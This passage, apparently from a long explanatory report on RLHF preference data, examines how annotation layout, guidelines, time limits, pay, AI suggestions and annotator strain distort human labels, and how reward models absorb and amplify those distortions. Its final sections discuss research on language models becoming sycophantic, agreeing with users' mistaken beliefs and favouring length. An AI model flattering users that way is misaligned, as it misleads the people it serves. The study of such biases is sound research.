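| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

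Annotators labelled between just over a quarter and a third of the tweets as hate speech, depending on the layout. Those who saw both labels on one screen used each label least often. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or compared the categories so closely that they exaggerated the difference. Kern and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, partly because they always listed hate speech first on that screen.

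In the last two layouts, annotators used each label less often when it came second. This is consistent with another experiment in Beck (2025), *Improving Annotation Quality*, where annotators became slightly less likely to call a post hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

The direction of the layout effect is hard to predict. Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which annotators labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when the questions were on a single screen and 34–35% when they were on separate screens. In the later experiment, separating the questions increased the share. A designer therefore can't correct for layout by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

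Kern and colleagues then trained the language model BERT on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and tweets without it, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. No layout was best for both, and because the test labels came from the same five layouts, the scores can't show which layout produced the most accurate labels.

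Agreement figures would not reveal this error either, because a layout biases everyone who uses it in the same direction. A similar bias could arise in HelpSteer3-Preference, where annotators rated each answer on five scales before comparing the two. Someone who has just scored both bread answers for correctness may give the wrong fact more weight than someone who has just scored them for helpfulness.

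### Rating answers singly or in pairs

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compares two annotation formats on RLHF data released by Anthropic. Thirty-three computer science graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers, with two students assigned to each pair. Each student judged the same material in both formats, at different times. In one format, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose the better one or neither, and noted how large the difference was. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

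Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, although developers usually collect comparisons because they expect them to be. Weighted kappa between students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons.

But the two formats often produced different labels. The preference implied by a student's two ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Two different students making direct choices agreed 59% of the time, so by this measure, changing the format altered the labels about as much as replacing the student.

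Many of these mismatches involved ties, where a student gave both answers the same score. If ties count as compatible with either choice, students matched one another 81% of the time and themselves 88% of the time, so they still reversed about one in eight of their own verdicts.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. This is plausible, because an annotator who reads both bread answers together may spot the wrong fact in the long one when the short one contradicts it, but may miss it when reading the long answer alone. However, the students did not repeat either format, so some of the difference could be the ordinary inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found when people scored nearly identical items twice.

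Pooling both kinds of label didn't help much either, raising overall agreement only from 0.44 to 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha.

### Breaking the task into parts

*Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) found that people did better on three simple tasks when the tasks were divided, the opposite of what we would expect if fragmentation damaged judgement. Each of the 110 participants did one kind of task in both whole and divided form. Some added up ten prices on a receipt, both all at once and one at a time with a running total. Others sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, both all together and by comparing two lines at a time. The rest transcribed 30 seconds of speech, both as a single recording and in five short clips.

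Adding and sorting took longer when divided into smaller steps. Without interruptions, the divided receipt task took about 42 seconds longer. But people made fewer errors on the divided versions of all three tasks, and 77% preferred them. Cheng and colleagues think the extra steps, such as writing down a running total, meant people didn't have to keep everything in their heads.

They chose tasks that divide cleanly and have a correct answer, and they note that many complex tasks have no obvious structure like this. The same person also did every part of a task, so she knew what had come before. A platform that sends each part to a different worker would lose that advantage.

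Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied more complex work in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They followed 22 online workers in six teams as they built web applications using workflows that divided the project in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often prevented them from changing the plan when they needed to. These were case studies without comparison teams, so we can't tell whether workers would have built something better without a fixed plan. The case studies do support Manwaring and Wood's point that a written procedure can't cover everything.

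Comparing two long answers has something in common with both cases. Suppose one answer claims that bread goes stale only because it dries out. An annotator can check this claim separately, and the check has a correct answer, like adding up a receipt. With a checklist, she will probably miss fewer errors of this kind. But how much the mistake matters depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Retelny and colleagues' evidence fits this second judgement better, though not closely, since an annotator works for minutes and doesn't have to coordinate with a team.

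Designers sometimes have annotators score separate qualities instead of giving a single verdict. Someone then has to decide how much each quality counts. In this example, an annotator has scored both bread answers out of 5.

| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Total with equal weights | Total if accuracy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Long | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The long answer wins with equal weights, and the short one wins if accuracy counts double. A designer who sets the weights therefore decides the comparison, even though the annotator supplies every score. This is a small instance of Braverman's separation of conception from execution. The advantage over asking for a single verdict is that the designer can state the weights and change them, whereas an annotator who weighs everything in her head may not know how she did it.

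Scoring each quality separately doesn't always increase agreement. In the first round of HelpSteer2 ratings, annotators agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness, although coherence sounds narrower and easier to judge. Perhaps nearly all the answers were coherent, so annotators had few real differences to agree about and chance agreement was high.

### The case for standard instructions

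Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, treat labelling as a form of survey. Survey researchers describe four steps in answering a question: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and fitting that judgement to the available options. People can go wrong at any step. If one annotator thinks −3 means that the left-hand answer is much better and another thinks it means that the right-hand answer is, their disagreement doesn't show what either of them prefers.

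Standard instructions can remove errors like this one without changing anyone's opinion. Eckman and colleagues recommend testing instructions on a few people first, writing them in plain language and putting definitions on the screen instead of behind a link. They also recommend showing items in a different random order to each annotator, so that tiredness and the influence of the previous item don't always affect the same items. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) also recommends practice rounds and short tasks.

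Standard instructions can leave annotators free to judge for themselves, even when a developer wants to know what people really think. Röttger and colleagues gave everyone in their opinion group the same wording, the same posts in the same order and the same two options, and still left the judgement to them. Critics of platforms who treat every standard instruction as a loss of discretion are therefore counting many harmless ones. Written rules are also easier to challenge than private interpretations, but only if people can read them, and vendors mostly keep their guidelines confidential.

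Instructions that standardise how annotators understand a task are harder to defend when they also determine their judgements. A rule that one factual error always outweighs extra detail decides the bread pair for annotators, even though it looks like a clarification of "better". Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, since rigid rules can stop annotators from using the everyday understanding that the researcher wanted to capture.

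A designer may not know how many labels the guidelines decided, because a label that follows a guideline looks the same as one the annotator chose when no guideline covered the item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. A designer could then tell the two kinds of label apart and see whether annotators who disagreed had applied different guidelines.

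### Are annotators confused, or do they disagree?

The measurement argument assumes that much disagreement is error. But annotators may instead disagree because they value different things, in which case instructions that produce agreement hide those differences. The rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment fits both explanations, since the guidelines could have cleared up confusion about what counts as hateful or overridden sincere opinions.

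Other evidence suggests that much disagreement is sincere. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which people disagreed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful. If careless clicking had caused the variation, it should have affected both topics. They also cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate comments as toxic.

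A difference between groups isn't always worth preserving, though. In other work that Röttger and colleagues cite, annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Some of them may have held a considered view, but others probably misread a dialect they didn't know. In Beck's work, annotators' first language affected how they labelled hate speech, which might similarly reflect different norms or missed nuances. Random error can't explain such patterns, but some of the annotators may still be wrong.

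Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the sets of strongly disputed items in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. If two students disagreed about a pair because they valued different things, we would expect them to disagree in both formats. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. Some of the difference could be chance, since only two students judged each pair, but the result is a reason not to assume that every disagreement reflects a clash of values.

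A developer would need many annotators and some repeated judgements to tell whether disagreement over a particular pair comes from carelessness or a real difference of opinion. Röttger and colleagues describe one study that collected labels from 641 people on just 15 posts. HelpSteer2-Preference had so few annotators per pair that a lone dissenter could be careless or could represent a third of the public.

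### When agreement comes at the expense of validity

Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The team concentrated on getting high agreement between annotators and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic domestic mishaps, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Counting the people who get hurt could reasonably produce this result, and the counts could be accurate, but few viewers would accept them as a measure of violence.

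How much a rule distorts labels depends on how closely it matches what the label is supposed to measure. Annotators lose nothing by following a procedure to count the words in an answer, and little by following a sound one to check a factual claim. Helpfulness is harder to write rules for, because no written definition covers everything readers mean by it. A designer who wants near-perfect agreement has to replace it with something annotators can apply uniformly, such as the number of errors.

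Suppose annotators are told to choose the answer with fewer errors, and on 850 of 1,000 pairs this is also the answer most readers prefer. If the annotators all apply the rule correctly, they will agree on every pair but misreport readers' preferences on the other 150. These mistakes will tend to favour short answers that have few errors because they make few claims. The 150 labels are wrong if the developer wants to know what readers find helpful, but correct if its policy is to minimise errors.

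The developer could find the 150 pairs by asking some of the chatbot's intended users to judge a sample of the same answers without the rule. Kraus and Kroll argue that where users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on judgements that represent those users. Comparing the annotators' labels with these users' choices would show whether the guidelines had removed confusion or led annotators to answer a different question.

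## Do time pressure, pay and strain make labels worse?

Guidelines do little good if annotators have no time to follow them. Labour process theory suggests that workers deliberate less when the pace is imposed on them, and many data workers say they have too little time to be accurate. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by randomly assigning workers different time limits, standards and bonuses. Those experiments used tasks other than comparing chatbot answers, so their results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

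### Settling for a good enough answer

Satisficing means taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon described it in 1956, and Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys in 1991, as *Cascading Biases* (2022) recounts. An annotator comparing the two bread answers might see that the long one has headings and examples, decide it looks fine, and choose it without checking any facts.

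According to *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025), survey respondents settle for good-enough answers more often when questions are long or complex or come late in the survey. Preference labelling can involve all three. Respondents will even give false answers to reduce their workload, according to research that Kern and colleagues cite.

An annotator in a hurry needs something quick to judge by, such as length or a confident tone. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating model answers treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive the answers were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and that assertiveness skewed their judgement of errors.

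*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots. The paper warns that some voters may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting. It also cites evidence that the opening of an answer has a disproportionate influence, as we would expect if people stop reading early.

None of this evidence compares hurried readers with unhurried ones, so the same cues may also influence people who have plenty of time. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure makes annotators rely on superficial features, and suggest pay that doesn't penalise careful deliberation, but they offer this as advice rather than as a finding.

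Favouring longer answers is sometimes reasonable. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged legal answers whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Comparing two answers took a median of 1.92 minutes and identified the better one more reliably than scoring them against a detailed rubric, which took 4.73 minutes. Length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance, assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. The annotators may have been taking a shortcut, but a good legal answer is often longer because it covers more exceptions.

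### Why speed is a poor measure of care

Hard items take longer to label and also produce more errors, so a company can't tell whether time pressure causes mistakes just by checking whether its faster annotators make more of them. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an older dataset in which about 2,500 people had labelled photographs with no time limit. Around 95% of them had spent longer, on average, on the images they got wrong than on those they got right. This doesn't mean that spending less time would have made them more accurate.

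Preference data are no easier to interpret. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked seven people to compare 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The fastest person took a median of 108 seconds per pair, so reading both stories in full would have required 500 words a minute, even with no time spent on the ratings. Leaving out this person changed the overall result no more than leaving out some much slower annotators did. That is reassuring about one fast worker, but it wouldn't reveal a shortcut that all seven shared.

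*ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time was only a weak signal of how strongly annotators preferred an answer. Adjusting for text length made little difference, possibly because annotators skimmed the long texts.

### Time limits

Random assignment avoids this problem because it tends to give each group a similar mix of careful and careless people. Lim and colleagues asked 30 workers to identify the breed of dog in 250 photographs, choosing from ten breeds. Each photograph disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the worker's group, but workers had unlimited time to answer. Average accuracy was 88% with 0.1 seconds, 98% with 1 second and 96% with 2.5 seconds.

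The small drop at 2.5 seconds could be due to chance, because each group had only ten people, or to boredom, because nobody could answer early. James cites this study as evidence that strict limits lower workers' satisfaction, but Lim and colleagues concluded from a mood questionnaire that workers preferred shorter limits.

Even with a tenth of a second, workers mostly made different mistakes. When Lim and colleagues sampled three workers from that group and kept only the images on which a large majority agreed, they lost over a third of the images, but more than 99% of the remaining labels were correct. Checking for agreement protects preference labels less. A choice between two answers can go wrong in only one way, so hurried annotators who all judge by length will choose the same wrong answer. James also warns that tight deadlines may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons.

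In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers rate how relevant documents were to a search topic on a four-level scale. In one experiment, the document disappeared after a set time. The table shows how well the combined judgements of five workers matched an expert's, measured by kappa.

| Time with the document | Workers in the US | Workers in India |
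|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 15 seconds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 7 seconds | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 seconds | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Workers all started with a 30-second limit and worked down to 3 seconds, so they were most practised by the time they reached the shortest limit. This probably makes the short limits look better than they are, and the 30-second limit worse.

Maddalena and colleagues concluded that time limits improve judgement, but the gain looks small in the thesis. With a 15-second limit on every document, kappa was 0.49 for American workers, compared with 0.50 without a limit, and 0.50 for Indian workers, compared with 0.47. The two conditions were run separately, and workers weren't randomly assigned between them. Half the judgements made without a limit took about 13 seconds or less, so a 15-second cut-off can't have affected most of them.

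Maddalena tested whether many quick judgements are better than a few slow ones when the total working time is fixed. Each document got 150 seconds of work, enough for 25 judgements of 6 seconds each or three of 50 seconds. Quality was highest with five or six workers spending 25 to 30 seconds each.

How these results apply to chatbot answers depends on how long people need to judge them. A five-minute timer, like the one a GlobalLogic contractor described, probably wouldn't have interrupted most of the legal comparisons in JudgmentBench, but it would have cut short more than half of the story comparisons, which took a median of 5.2 minutes. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure and declined under severe pressure. If annotators respond in the same way, a moderate limit may be harmless for short answers but do a lot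 of harm on long ones.

### Long sessions

Tiredness could affect labels even without a timer. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) looked for this effect in nearly nine million image annotations made by Mechanical Turk workers over several months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy at describing images fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end. Workers who checked other people's answers became about 25% faster and agreed with the majority as often as before.

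About 7% of the people describing images, and 2% of those writing questions about them, satisficed by writing generic sentences that would fit almost any image. The sentences were accurate, so a check for errors wouldn't catch them.

These workers had two and a half hours for tasks that took about four minutes, and they could stop whenever they liked. The figures also exclude anyone who gave up before 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues' result shows that repetition alone needn't damage labels, but it is weak evidence about annotators on eight-hour shifts with a five-minute timer, who can't take extra time or stop when they like.

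*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a much smaller study, found that agreement between three annotators fell as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. They also repeated the same label more often, with the average run growing from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Fatigue could explain these changes, but so could a change in the texts, because the batches were not in random order.

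### Whether money buys better labels

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's 2009 experiments on crowdwork suggested that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality, and Rogstadius and colleagues found much the same in 2011. An annotator who already judges as well as she can may respond to higher pay by judging more pairs.

Bonuses that depend on quality have worked better, though not consistently. Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that such bonuses could improve work on tasks where extra effort improves the result. Proofreading a page a second time will turn up more mistakes, for example, but rereading an argument about cardiology may not help someone who can't follow it.

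Rules for rejecting work affect pay, because workers earn nothing for rejected work. Hata and colleagues had 1,134 workers check image descriptions and randomly assigned them a strict standard, which required 96% on hidden attention checks, or a lenient one, which required 70%. Half the workers could see their score and the standard. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference between them.

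Instead, the strict standard changed which workers stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it. The attention checks had obvious answers, so the people who left were presumably less careful. GlobalLogic's 97% target may also work by driving people out, but those who leave aren't necessarily the careless ones.

Some preference-labelling projects offer bonuses. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) paid $100 to the best quarter of its annotators for comparing tailored messages about vaccines. It also selected the most accurate workers and gave them regular feedback, and it had no comparison group without the bonus scheme, so the effect of the bonus is unknown.

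### Accepting a machine's suggestion

Annotators increasingly start from a model's proposed label, which changes how much work each answer takes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited through Prolific. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" were correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

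Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers randomised three things:

- **Effort:** half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to reject it.
- **First impressions:** the first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Pay:** half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

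Accepting a suggestion always took one click. A participant who had to supply a correction also needed to find the right row, year and type of emissions and enter the figure. Someone who was only fairly sure that a suggestion was wrong could avoid that work by accepting it.

As Beck and colleagues expected, people who had to supply corrections rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy over the last seven tables was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract mentions the missed errors but not that accuracy didn't fall. The same reluctance to reject suggestions would have done more harm if a larger share of them had been wrong.

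Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the bonus was worth about 7.5 pence on average, so participants may have thought it too small or too unlikely to bother with. Ability was probably a limit too, since participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

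Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but scepticism was measured, not assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, but slower participants were more accurate after adjustment for other differences. This change is another reason to distrust simple comparisons of fast and slow workers.

Extra work needn't distort labels if every answer requires it. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, workers had to give a reason for each judgement of a web page's relevance. Across 10,000 judgements, this requirement made the labels more reliable and added almost no time for experienced workers. NVIDIA's annotators also had to justify every choice. By contrast, Google told Gemini raters to note when they lacked expertise, which added work only for those who admitted it, so some may not have done so.

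Suggestions can also change labels when annotators aren't trying to save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked annotators to identify themes in conversations about subjects such as COVID-19 vaccination. Only some of the annotators saw labels suggested by a language model. The full experiment had 410 annotators, with five per quotation.

The labels chosen by a majority of annotators included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when annotators couldn't see them, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen displayed them. Annotators who saw suggestions took no less time, perhaps partly because they also had to rate them. They passed checks of basic understanding as often as the others and felt more confident, so many probably considered the suggestions and found them plausible, rather than clicking through to finish early.

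Of 200 quotations, unassisted annotators labelled 4 as describing a vaccine decision based on data, compared with 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's score against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though its answers hadn't changed. The assisted labels therefore couldn't serve as an independent check on the model, although the unassisted majority wasn't necessarily right about such subjective themes.

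The results of both experiments are most relevant to annotators who consult a chatbot before deciding, since neither experiment involved choosing between chatbot answers. A timer could strengthen the chatbot's influence on these annotators. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

### The strain hypothesis

Working conditions might also change what annotators like. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy, unconditional validation and prolonged emotional contact before any practical advice. Annotators might already be strained from content moderation work, or become strained while comparing answers to prompts about abuse or suicide.

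Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use hypothetical values to illustrate how strain could shift labels. If 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, that answer's share of the whole dataset rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

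They make five predictions, which would need different comparisons.

| Prediction | What researchers would compare |
|---|---|
| Annotators prefer validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Individual annotators' labels over time |
| Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral ones | Answers to different kinds of prompt |
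| Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models trained with different workforces |
| Affected models offer more validation relative to practical help | Answers to people in distress |
| Affected models give more support and fewer stock refusals on borderline safety prompts | Answers to prompts such as expressions of suicidal thoughts |

Of the five predictions, only the one about exposure concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company could also produce the patterns in the other four by deliberately designing a warm chatbot. Their proposed pilot study would measure the emotional style of three versions of an open model, but it wouldn't test the effect of strain on people. GPT-4o also supplied preference ratings used to train that model.

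Direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, as they admit, and most of what they cite about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. They base their prediction partly on attachment theory, in which distressed people seek closeness and safety, but exhausted annotators could instead become numb and prefer brisk answers. Someone who has read hundreds of messages from people in crisis may also have learned what helps such people, in which case a change in her preferences could improve her labels.

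### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have randomised both time and pay for people comparing chatbot answers and then checked their choices against careful judgement. A vendor could do this during ordinary production by giving the same pairs of answers to several groups of annotators, randomly assigned to no time limit, a generous limit or a short one. Within each group, some would earn an hourly wage, some a fee per task, and some a fee they would lose if a checker rejected the label.

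Experts would judge the same pairs separately, with no time limit, access to sources and written reasons for each choice. They should record real disagreements instead of forcing a single verdict. For matters of taste, the better standard would be the judgements of a large sample of the chatbot's users, with as much time as they wanted.

The mix of pairs would show what kind of error hurry causes. The longer answer would contain a serious mistake in some pairs, and the shorter answer would in others. If a short timer made annotators careless at random, they would do worse on both kinds. If it made them favour the longer answer, they would do worse when that answer was wrong and possibly better when the shorter one was. The vendor could build similar pairs to test whether annotators are swayed by how confident an answer sounds or how it is formatted.

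Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 independent judgements in each group, and more in practice because one person's judgements resemble each other. That is a small number for a company that buys tens of thousands of labels, but the company would also need to record how long each choice took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, although they are easy to collect.

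The experiment should run for weeks, since an hour's work on Prolific can't reproduce the fatigue of a full-time job or the fear of losing it. Researchers would also have to count the people who quit, because a harsh pay rule could appear to improve annotators' judgement when it had only driven some of them away. Strain is harder to test, because deliberately distressing people would be unethical, but a vendor could randomly give some annotators longer breaks or fewer disturbing prompts and see whether their preferences changed.

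## What happens to distorted labels in training?

Reward-model training gives a hurried label the same weight as a careful one. The damage from wrong labels therefore depends on how many there are and, even more, on whether they err in the same direction.

### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

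chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses A is 50%, and a large lead for A takes it close to 100%. Training infers the scores from annotators' choices. If a share p of annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap between A's score and B's is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

Suppose 75% of annotators, judging carefully, would choose the short, correct answer about stale bread over the long one with a mistake in it. The score gap is then ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10. Now suppose misclicks flip 20% of the labels at random. The short answer keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of the long answer's, so its share falls to 65% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) and the gap to 0.62. The short answer still scores higher, and collecting more labels makes it more likely to win a majority. With 100 such labels,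 it would do so more than 99% of the time.

The result is different if a share h of annotators always choose the longer answer. If 75% of the others choose the short one, its share of the votes is 0.75(1 − h). This falls below 50% once h passes one third, and the order of the two answers reverses. If h is 40%, the short answer gets 45% of the votes on average. It would still win a majority by luck about 13% of the time with 100 labels, but less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000, so collecting more data makes the wrong result more likely.

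| Annotators' behaviour | Share choosing the better answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| All judge carefully | 75% | 1.10 |
| 20% of labels flip at random | 65% | 0.62 |
| 20% choose the longer answer; the shorter is better | 60% | 0.41 |
| 40% choose the longer answer; the shorter is better | 45% | −0.20 |
| 40% choose the longer answer; the longer is better | 85% | 1.73 |

Developers rarely collect 100 labels on one pair, but a reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs together, so roughly the same arithmetic applies to each type of pair.

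The one-third threshold is specific to this example. If only 55% of careful annotators preferred the short answer, just over 9% of annotators choosing by length would be enough to reverse the order. A shortcut can also do harm without reversing the order. When 20% of annotators choose by length, the same difference in quality produces a gap of 0.41 if the better answer is shorter and 1.39 if it is longer. The reward model can best fit both gaps by rewarding length itself, and it will then reward length in answers no annotator has seen.

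### Why extra annotators may add little

People who work for the same vendor read the same guidelines, use the same screen and watch the same timer, so they may well go wrong on the same pairs. Survey statisticians estimate the resulting loss of information with a formula called the Kish design effect. If ρ is the correlation between annotators' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), n annotators are worth

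n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten annotators carry the information of about 1.8 (10 / 5.5). A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them can be worth more than 2.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed the strain hypothesis, apply the formula to 1,000 annotators in groups of 200. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, the average of their labels is about as precise as one from 48 independent annotators. This correlation is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure for preference labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that correlation alone makes an average less precise without biasing it. A shared preference for long answers shifts the average in their favour, even if each annotator acts independently.

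Measuring agreement won't necessarily reveal such a shift. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and on every pair 75% of careful annotators choose the better answer. Two annotators picked at random will agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). If 40% of annotators start always choosing the longer answer, agreement falls to 50.5% where the shorter answer is better and rises to 74.5% where the longer one is. Average agreement is still 62.5%, but the share of labels favouring the better answer has dropped from 75% to 65%.

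A company could notice the problem by looking at the two kinds of pair separately, but it would first have to suspect that length was affecting the labels. Reference items would help only if the shorter answer was correct in some of them and the client who wrote the answer key didn't share the annotators' preference for longer answers.

### Confidence, flattery and length

Researchers have found several systematic biases of this kind in real judgements. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports a study in which one group of crowdworkers scored model answers overall from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on the overall scores would teach it that factual accuracy matters little.

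An assertive tone made the crowdworkers more likely to miss factual errors. When the researchers checked a sample of the answers, they found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, although this may be partly because good answers sound more confident.

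Flattery is a better-known example. Developers call a model sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the origin of this behaviour in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and then estimated how well each feature predicted the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effects were modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

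In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a persuasive answer that endorsed a common misconception and another that explained why the misconception was wrong. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had designed the task so that looking anything up was not allowed, and people with a search engine might have done better.

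Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that annotators favour agreement less strongly than this account of sycophancy suggests. They used a language model to grade how much answers in three public datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

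When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how each project collected its labels. That would support the view that task design affects flattery, but the projects also had different participants, who judged different conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of task design.

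Longer answers are also over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, according to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Choosing the longer answer isn't always an error, as the legal comparisons in JudgmentBench suggested, and users sometimes ask for longer answers, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes. Developers who try to remove the bias can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be short or long, and found that an older model favoured wordiness while some leading models penalised it.

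### How training enlarges a small tilt

A preference that is weak in the labels can become strong in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why, using an idealised version of reinforcement learning. After training, the model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

original chance × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

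Suppose a model is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a frank one, and careful annotators would be evenly split between them. A shared bias moves the labels to 53% for the flattering answer, which produces a score gap of 0.12. If β is 1, the trained model will flatter 53% of the time, matching the labels. If β is 10, it will flatter 77% of the time, so training widens the flattering answer's lead from six points to 54.

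Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that endorse a user's false belief score higher, on average, than answers that correct it. Under heavier training, a few endorsements with exceptionally high scores can have the same effect, even if corrections score higher on average. The effect nearly vanishes if the original model almost always corrects the user, because training then has few endorsements to promote.

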